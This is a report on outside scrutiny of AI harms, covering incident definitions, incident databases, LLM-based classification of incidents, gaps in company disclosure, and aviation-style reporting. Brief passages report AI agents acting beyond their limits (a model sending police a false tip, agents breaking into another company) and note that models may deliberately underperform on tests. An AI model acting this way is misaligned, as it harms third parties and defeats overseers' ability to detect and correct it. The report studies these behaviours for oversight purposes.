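# Independent evaluation of AI incidents and AI companies: incident databases, audits and ratings

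## What counts as an AI incident, and what outsiders can examine

Independent evaluation of AI incidents and AI companies examines what happened when an AI system caused harm and how well its developer manages the risk of further harm. It is done by people outside the firms that build these systems, including academics, non-profit groups, journalists, regulators and hired auditors. Outside evaluation is needed mainly because the firm that built a system usually knows the most about its failures but also has the most to lose by describing them.

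The term "AI incident" does not yet have a settled meaning. Perset and Aranda (2024) called it an emerging term and proposed a definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries). Others have widely adopted that definition, but not everyone who counts incidents uses it.

### Incidents, hazards and near-misses

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to include psychological harm as harm to health, a company's financial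 loss as harm to property, and deliberate misuse as use. A developer can cause an incident before releasing a system, for example by infringing copyright during training.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near-miss is an event that could have ended in an incident but didn't. The OECD counts near-misses as hazards, but a hazard can also be a standing condition that nothing has yet triggered.

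The same software fault can count as an incident, a near-miss or a hazard, depending on whether it produces a wrong recommendation and whether someone catches it before it causes harm. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to suggest drug doses. A child arrives from a clinic that records weight in pounds, and the system reads the number as kilograms and recommends a little over twice the right dose. If a nurse gives the dose and the child falls ill, the hospital has had an incident. If the pharmacist notices that the dose looks wrong and stops it, that is a near-miss. If a technician discovers the fault before any patient arrives from that clinic, it is a hazard.

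Some versions are harder to classify. If the nurse gives the double dose and the child is fine, this looks like a near-miss, but only because the child was lucky. In another version, the same software gives slightly too much to two hundred children in a dozen hospitals over a year. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsettled questions about such cases: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people and deployments.

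Definitions of an incident also vary between organisations. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", as Sidhu and colleagues point out. It would therefore count the dosing error the pharmacist caught as an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. Mandatory reporting laws tend to set a higher threshold, mostly serious harm that has already occurred. US federal guidance uses a different test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, concerns "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It defines a near-miss as an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The dosing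 error would probably be neither, because the system was doing its assigned job, though badly. Totals from different schemes therefore mean little side by side unless their definitions have been compared.

### Examining events and examining companies

Some tools for outside scrutiny start from an event. An incident database records the failures that have become known. A reporting rule sets out what a company must tell an authority, and how soon. An investigation examines why a single event happened.

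Audits and ratings examine companies, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An audit checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. A rating compares several companies on the same list of questions, often using what they publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For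 frontier developers, the paper adds that the auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

A company's incident record is an ambiguous measure of its quality. A hospital with no logged dosing errors may have excellent software, or it may have a pharmacist who fixes the errors without recording them. Similarly, an AI developer with few known incidents might have good controls, few users or poor monitoring. Brundage and colleagues also argue that harm can arise from a model that a company never releases, and a database that relies on public reports will rarely catch that. However, Sidhu and colleagues stress that real use produces failures that assessments before release did not anticipate. An auditor could approve every procedure at a company that makes dosing software without considering that a clinic might weigh children in pounds. Examining incidents is partly a way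 to check whether people examining companies looked in the right places.

### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders draw on four kinds of evidence: press reports, company disclosures, tests of public models, and privileged access to records and staff.

Press reports are easy to collect, and they cover harms that the company itself may have no way of seeing. Sidhu and colleagues note that when a failure's effects are widely dispersed, detection depends entirely on the people affected complaining to the operator, the police or a reporter. The sick child might make the local paper if the parents talked, but the pharmacist's catch almost certainly would not, so the press is a poor source for near-misses. Press reports also go unchecked. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI incident databases rely mainly on media reports and lack investigators like those who examine aviation incidents.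 The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which describes a tracker built from news articles, acknowledges that the tracker probably captures only a subset of events and that the OECD does not independently verify the reports.

Press coverage of AI incidents depends on what interests reporters and readers as well as on how much harm occurs. The AI Incident Database warns that coverage can reflect political bias, conflicts of interest and editors' sense of what readers care about. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of attention, while others declined or came and went. If reports of one kind of harm double in a year, the harm may have become more common, or reporters may have become more interested in it. Press reports are good evidence that a kind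 of failure happens, but weak evidence of how often it happens and usually even weaker evidence of why.

Company disclosures can explain why an incident happened, because the company holds the logs, and can describe near-misses that outsiders would never hear about. But companies have a conflict of interest, and they can disclose only what they have noticed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that a model under test at the AI developer Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond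 Frontier Models*. Automated monitoring also has gaps in more ordinary settings. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A company's silence is therefore not much evidence of safety, even if the company is honest.

Outsiders can test public models without the developer's cooperation. They can run a model through a set of tasks and publish the method so that others can repeat it. With the dosing software, a tester could reproduce the error by entering a weight in pounds, but only if they thought to try pounds. They would not learn whether the manufacturer already knew about the error. Testing a public product also can't reveal much about systems that a developer uses only internally or offers to selected customers with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public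 information to matter more over time, partly for this reason and partly because more capable models may deliberately perform below their ability on tests.

Privileged access lets outsiders interview staff and examine what the public can't see: a model's inner workings, records of its training, and internal decisions about risk. They might then learn what the developer knew. One investigation with such access is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident. Government testers have also used early access. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American AI institutes found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with.

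But the company grants the access, usually under a private contract, and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the outsiders may publish. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, says that recent voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. Readers must also take much of such an investigation on trust, since they cannot inspect the records themselves. Even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

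Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules when the incidents of 2026 occurred. According to GovAI, the public nevertheless learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms and the companies that AI agents had breached. This is much of the reason people keep comparing AI with aviation.

### Why aviation is the usual model

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The pilots had told their company, but there was no system for sharing this information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). The US government opened one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in April 1976.

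Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can voluntarily and confidentially report unsafe events or situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for the system and gives reporters limited immunity. NASA runs it, so the people who read the reports do not hand out penalties. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who breaks a rule inadvertently avoids a fine or a suspended certificate by filing a report within ten days, provided the FAA has not found a violation by that person in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes anything that identifies the reporter and destroys the original report.

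NASA's aviation safety reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year). These counts don't measure danger. They fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when far fewer planes were flying. The reports are useful because they reveal individual hazards and show which problems recur. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts, many of them about mundane problems. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport committed to repainting, enlarging and moving an X on a patch of pavement that crews might mistake for an active taxiway. As Hoefer points out, near-misses can add to what we learn from a single accident by showing what repeatedly comes close to failing.

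AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA opens channels for developers to share near-misses with the three agencies, but using them is voluntary. Developers who report candidly also mostly lack protection. A frank report on an AI failure may state what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. GovAI recommends trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to early and candid reports, along with near-miss reporting and rules on which data developers must preserve.

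AI reporting rules also do not reliably lead to independent investigations like those the National Transportation Safety Board conducts into aviation accidents in the United States. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a proposal to improve the EU system by following aviation's example, separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigation authorities.

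The arrangement would not be simple to copy, because aviation's immunity protects individuals, and there are many pilots. In frontier AI the party with the most to lose is often a company, and there are so few companies that removing the name from a report might not conceal which one it concerns. Other industries also offer precedents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and compares systems on seven points, including who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens afterwards.

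*Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 poster by Turri and Dzombak, also raised a technical objection, that aviation problems typically come from faulty components shared by many aircraft, whereas AI failures up to then had been specific to one system and its setting. That contrast seems weaker now that many products run on the same few general-purpose models, because a flaw in one model can appear in every product that uses it. The poster's other argument, which has held up better, was that observers can often learn little about the cause of an AI failure from what they can see. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) adds that new data or retraining can introduce faults at many points in a system's life. An investigator therefore needs a dated history of those changes as well as a description of the incident.

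## The AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker

Editors of the AI Incident Database sort news stories, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI into numbered incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the database. By September 2026 the numbering had reached 1,697, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project, uses language models to classify each of those incidents by cause, kind of harm and severity. The tracker adds no incidents of its own, so any incident missing from the database is also missing from the tracker.

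### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its *About* page encourages people to do so even if they are unsure whether something qualifies. But very few people do most of the work: the page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the archive. Anonymous submitters account for 156, and the next named contributor for 93.

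The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to keep reports separate from incidents. A report is a single source document, while an incident is the editors' short summary of an event, with a number, a date and all the relevant reports attached. If ten newspapers cover the same robotaxi crash, the database can gain ten reports but only one incident. If a lawsuit or recall follows a year later, editors normally add it to the same incident as another report.

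To open a new incident, an editor needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. An AI system does not count as a cause if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This rules out a leak of staff data from a company's AI programme through ordinary bad access controls, but not a scam that uses a cloned voice, even though the cloning software worked as designed. The harm must also go beyond ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot that invents a legal citation in a private draft has made an error, which becomes an incident if a lawyer files the draft in court.

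Near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the injury, as when a pharmacist stops a double dose that the software recommended. If the software's own dose limit blocks the recommendation, the event usually doesn't qualify. The database files a fault that has not yet led to harm or near harm as an "issue".

Because the editors do not investigate the allegations themselves, they use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles, and remove them once a company admits an event or a court makes a finding. They prefer to date an incident by the day of the event or of the first harm, but use the date of a lawsuit or publication if nothing better is available.

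### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents to identify what makes some hard to record. Timing is one problem. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, since many of the children went into foster care. Editors recorded the case as one incident, but they could also have treated every family as a separate incident.

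Repeated failures are also hard to count. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, but a single entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that public reports often group such crashes together without the details needed to tell them apart. A dozen similar crashes can therefore add either one or twelve incidents to the total, depending on how journalists or regulators reported them.

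The database classes a new event as a "variant" of an existing incident when the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons. But Atherton and McGregor let editors open a full incident instead if merging the events would hide that they involved different actors or places. They also allow a disinformation campaign and a single deepfake within it to have separate incident numbers, with the same article supporting both. These rules seem sensible for an archive that people search, but they make it awkward to count incidents.

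Some harms are visible only across a large group of people. One entry concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any individual viewer was harmed, although the effect on politics might be serious. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with other incidents.

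Some facts about an incident can't be recovered. Reporters seldom know which version of a model was running, and the developer may have kept poor logs or lost them. Even with perfect logs, determining whether an AI system caused a harm requires guessing what would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues argue that mandatory reporting would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

### Three ways to sort the same incidents

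The database hosts three taxonomies. Outside groups contribute them and remain responsible for their quality, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy of harm for the AI Incident Database. It separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. CSET's annotators repeatedly refined their definitions to make their answers more consistent, but some disagreement remained, partly because people with different backgrounds have different views of what counts as harm.

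The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers the technical causes of AI incidents. An annotator records what the system was for, what techniques it used and what went wrong, marks each answer as known or potential, and saves the passage that supports it. This method suits press reports, which often allow only an educated guess about the cause. The taxonomy is of little use, however, when someone does harm with a working tool, for example by making a convincing deepfake, because there is no technical failure to classify.

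The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that researchers compiled from many earlier lists. Its causal part classifies harms by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Its domain part has 24 subdomains under seven broad headings: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

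Under CSET's categories, the double dose given to the child because software read pounds as kilograms would count as a tangible harm to health. Under GMF's, the cause would be a failure to handle units, marked as potential unless someone had confirmed it. Under MIT's, the case would fall under system failures, as unintentional and after deployment. These classifications are compatible, but each is useful to a different reader.

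Classifying incidents by hand is slow, and by 2024 annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 incidents and GMF to 188. MIT uses a language model to classify incidents, so its categories now cover the whole database.

### How the tracker classifies incidents

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the pipeline behind the tracker, which Mylius built while a fellow at GovAI. The software sends each incident to a language model twice. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, writes a summary, lists the harms and picks the MIT categories. In the second, it rates each harm's severity from the structured list of harms alone. Mylius withheld the original articles at this stage because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. A harm overlooked in the first call therefore presumably never gets a proper rating.

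The tracker scores the severity of each type of harm separately, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It originally covered ten types, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, and now covers 13. It also assigns each incident one of the four risk levels in the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. The model writes a short justification for every decision, so that a person can later see where it went wrong.

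In early spot-checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more systematic test. The team chose ten incidents, with one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three domains with the most incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and separately classified every incident, using the model's instructions and no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating.

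Eight models classified the same incidents. Four were Anthropic's: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The team compared the models' answers with the consensus on five taxonomies: harm severity, EU risk level, cause, domain and subdomain. The standard for each taxonomy was how well the two humans had agreed before their discussion.

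For cause, domain and subdomain, the team counted exact matches. That would be crude for severity, where confusing a 2 with a 3 matters less than confusing a 1 with a 5. For severity and EU risk level, it also used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of levels on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that one rater put at level i and the other at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to the square of the gap between the two levels, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse.

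If one reviewer rates four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 1, 2, 3 and 2, the squared gaps are 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average 1. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the first reviewer's four scores with each of the second's, which gives 16 squared gaps that add up to 32 and average 2. (The divisor in the weights cancels out.) Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the second reviewer had given the last incident a 3 instead of a 2, the reviewers would still match exactly on three of the four incidents and the chance average would still be 2, but the observed average would fall to 0.25 and kappa would rise to 0.875.

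Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. If two reviewers each give nine incidents a 1 and one incident a 2, but disagree about which deserves the 2, they agree on eight out of ten. Kappa is still about −0.11, because reviewers who nearly always give a 1 would be expected to agree slightly more often than that by chance.

Agreement between the two human reviewers was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level, which a common rule of thumb calls "fair" and "moderate". The severity figure may partly reflect lopsided ratings, since most incidents cause no harm in most categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* page, from an earlier stage of the project, noted that only one incident in the database had scored above negligible for environmental damage. But the low agreement also suggests that severity is hard to judge from press reports, even for people who follow the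 same instructions.

With the original instructions, several models met or beat the human figure on severity, cause and domain, and all eight did so comfortably on cause. The models that fell short on subdomain missed the human figure by about one incident. The models did badly on EU risk level, where four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning agreement worse than chance. Of their errors on risk level, 43% put the risk too high and 57% too low, so the models weren't consistently too strict or too lenient.

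The team then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the EU instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

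### What ten incidents can settle

A test on ten incidents shows little about how accurately a model classifies incidents. Domain, subdomain and EU risk level each have one rating per incident, so a single changed answer moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points. A model that gets seven out of ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%, using a standard 95% interval. At least 14 of the 24 subdomains went untested. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from the same ten incidents and are not 100 independent tests. The repository's team acknowledges the small sample and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

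Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications in the revised instructions after seeing which answers were wrong, and the team then tested them on the same ten incidents. Higher scores could therefore mean that the clarifications express what the EU's categories mean, or only that they fix the quirks of these cases. The team also picked the best of several combinations of model and prompt, and the top score in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck. A fair test needs incidents that weren't used to write the instructions. The team plans a larger study and says it will hold back some human-reviewed incidents.

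The human benchmark also calls for caution because the team measured the humans against each other but the models against the consensus, which is probably an easier target. If two reviewers make independent errors of similar size, each should agree with the truth better than with the other, because only one person's errors lower the agreement. In the simplest statistical model, a correlation of 0.56 between the reviewers implies one of about 0.75 between either reviewer and the truth. This is only a rough guide, since the consensus is not the truth and kappa is not quite a correlation. Still, a model could score above 0.56 against the consensus and be less reliable than either human.

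*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, provides better evidence that language models can sort incidents by type. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to label incidents by MIT's 24 subdomains, who was harmed and which companies were involved. On 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92. The project used different written instructions from the tracker's and did not rate severity, so the result doesn't validate the tracker. It does give more reason to trust the tracker's domain labels than its severity scores.

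### What the incidents are about

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the largest domain in the database is malicious actors, followed by the domain of system safety, failures and limitations. Most of the malicious cases are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. People intentionally caused about half of all incidents. Only 2% of incidents arose before deployment. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

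The tracker puts 5% of incidents in the EU's "unacceptable" category and 26% in "high risk". In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the figures were 3% and 35%. The archive has grown, but a change of model or instructions might also explain the shift, because the models did worst on this taxonomy. The figures therefore don't show that incidents have become less risky on average.

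The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that fraud and manipulation made up a larger share of incidents every year between 2021 and 2025, as did intentional harm in general. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share that the tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen.

These are shares of a growing total, so the falling share of capability failures does not mean that AI systems fail less often. If capability failures went from 60 incidents out of 100 to 90 out of 300, their share would halve while their number rose by 50%. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024.

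### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in the database depends on how often people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported in the press and then reach the database's editors. Of these, only the rate of harm reflects how safe AI is. AI use has grown enormously since 2022, and the chance that a harm is recorded has probably changed too, as AI became a regular subject for reporters.

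Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English. It probably underrepresents harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations, and harm that looks like routine administration. For example, a celebrity deepfake makes the news, but an algorithm that quietly turns down benefit claims may never be reported. The AI Incident Database's roundup for early 2026 states that deepfake scams were prominent in reporting and that the database's new entries reflected this. At least part of the recorded rise in fraud since 2021 could therefore come from more articles about fraud, though cheap voice cloning has probably also increased fraud itself.

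The yearly count also depends partly on editors' time, and one editor, Atherton, is responsible for more than half of all new incidents. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, some of them years old (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). In September 2026 it added an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, based on a local television report from October 2022. Totals for past years keep rising as editors find old cases.

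Comparing companies is even harder. Suppose people use one company's product a billion times a year and it harms them once in every ten million uses. If a fifth of those 100 harms reach the database, it records 20 incidents. People use a smaller rival's product ten million times a year, and it harms them once in every million uses. If a tenth of those ten harms reach the database, it records one incident. The first company has 20 times as many recorded incidents, although its product is ten times safer per use.

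Incident counts alone don't show which company's products are safer. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched incidents to listed American companies and counted 86 for Alphabet, 81 for Meta, 36 for Tesla, 35 for Microsoft and nine for Apple. Alphabet owns a search engine, YouTube and the robotaxi company Waymo, so it can appear in many kinds of incidents. In seven of Meta's cases, the company had only hosted something that other people made or did. The sample covered only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. To rank these firms by safety, one would need to know how much people used each product and how likely the press was to notice when it failed. Nobody has that information for most AI products. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

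### What companies told their investors

Companies' own disclosures might provide a check on press coverage, which may distort the record. In the United States, listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and shorter reports after major events. Companies can be legally liable for misleading investors in these filings, so they have some reason to be accurate.

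Chincholikar and Chawla looked for AI incidents in companies' SEC filings. They started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept the 307 they could confidently tie to a company that files with the SEC. These incidents involved 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months, using terms for the specific event, the technology and the kind of harm.

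Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, in their filings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors accounted for two incidents, one of them connected with a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta. In three other cases, the authors found a legal consequence, such as an investigation, but no clear description of the incident. This category is uncertain because a second coder disagreed about all three cases, and on review the authors reclassified one as identified. They found nothing in the filings related to 22 incidents.

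For the remaining 278 incidents, the filings had only generic language about risk, from which an investor could learn that AI is risky but seldom that an incident had happened. To count, the language needed to mention only the same class of technology or the same class of harm as the incident. A company whose chatbot defamed someone would qualify by warning that chatbots might infringe copyright. The language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

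The researchers checked whether their search had missed disclosures by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents. They found no missed disclosures, which makes a miss rate above about 7% unlikely. Filings covered two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 most limited ones. These numbers are too small to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often, and the difference could be large or zero.

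None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They must disclose what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a chatbot's error rarely affects the share price of a company the size of Alphabet. Cybersecurity incidents have their own SEC reporting requirement, but AI incidents had no equivalent in the period studied. The study also began with incidents that were already public, so it can't show how often companies told investors about failures that the press had missed. That would be the most useful thing to know when checking the press record.

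Allmendinger and colleagues instead examined whether the company had ever warned of that kind of risk. They combined the AI Incident Database with two other collections, including the OECD's monitor, and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed both before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after. Chincholikar and Chawla found at least some related language for over 90% of incidents, but the difference probably comes from Allmendinger and colleagues' stricter matching. The two studies agree that companies rarely report their own incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues put the share at below 2%.

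Companies' warnings depended heavily on who bore the harm. Their filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which can cost a company money directly. They covered it for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news environment or to elections, where no single victim is well placed to hold the company to account. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned about in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or afterwards.

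## The OECD's incident monitor and common reporting format

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for the work that a few editors do at the AI Incident Database. Its published method has no step at which a person approves an entry. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD also wrote the definitions the software applies and a common format for reporting incidents.

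### How the monitor finds incidents

According to the OECD's methodology, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into "events". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, which number about 1,000 a day.

Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and everything else. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes events that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. The models repeat this on the individual articles, and the most common answer becomes the event's label. If an event looks like an incident from its summary but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, it is labelled a hazard.

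Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, kind of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. Finally, to find duplicates, the software converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing entries with the most similar numbers, and uses o3-mini to check whether the new event belongs with any of them.

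This description may be out of date. It lists three labels, but explanations attached to recent entries mention two more, "complementary information" and "beneficial use". It also gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 entries a day and an average of 30. The higher figure fits recent growth of about 29 entries a day over the 25 days after 10 November 2026, when the OECD listed about 18,935.

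The monitor's total is a poor guide to trends. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024) reported over 12,000 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024, under a method that the OECD replaced that November. Since then the total has grown by only about nine a day on average. Either the daily number has risen steeply or the OECD dropped many old entries when it reclassified them.

The OECD also tracks incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events. According to the monitor's front page, this share has fallen, while the OECD presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* described it as stable. Using a share corrects for growing press interest in AI, but not for growing use of AI. The share can also fall without any drop in the number of harmful events, for example if companies launch more products and the press covers them.

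### What the OECD's definitions let in

Perset and Aranda based the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and on the EU's draft AI Act. They also defined more severe grades, including serious incidents and disasters. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Small incidents can add up to a serious one, so a regulator could treat two hundred slight overdoses from the same hospital software as a single serious incident. But each country may decide what "serious" means.

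The definitions cover some harms that narrower schemes leave out. Hate speech and misinformation count as violations of rights, and damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property. Disrupting an election can count as disrupting critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way. The harm can be indirect or come from several AI systems interacting.

Including hazards makes the biggest difference. The AI Incident Database requires a specific event, but Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents, which seems to cover almost any AI risk.

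Of the 20 newest entries on the monitor on 5 December 2026, 12 were hazards. One was a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, about human extinction. Another was Tesla's plan for its cars to drive themselves worldwide by 2027, and five concerned fears that AI would break widely used encryption. Including these wasn't obviously wrong given the definition, but anyone counting how often AI hurts people would first need to exclude the hazards.

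### A standard form with 29 questions

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed a form that any country could use. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

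Seven of the resulting 29 questions are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are optional, so a valid report need not identify the system. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because someone who was refused a loan may not know whose software was used. The same rules would be too lenient for a company reporting on its own product, and Perset and colleagues allow for versions of the form that make more questions mandatory.

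It is not clear that any national authority has adopted the framework. Perset and colleagues encouraged authorities to test it, but neither their paper nor the monitor's methodology names one that uses it. Perset and colleagues also planned to test it by letting people submit incidents to the monitor, a process that the OECD describes as still in development. The framework's clearest use so far is in the monitor, whose software fills in several of the same fields.

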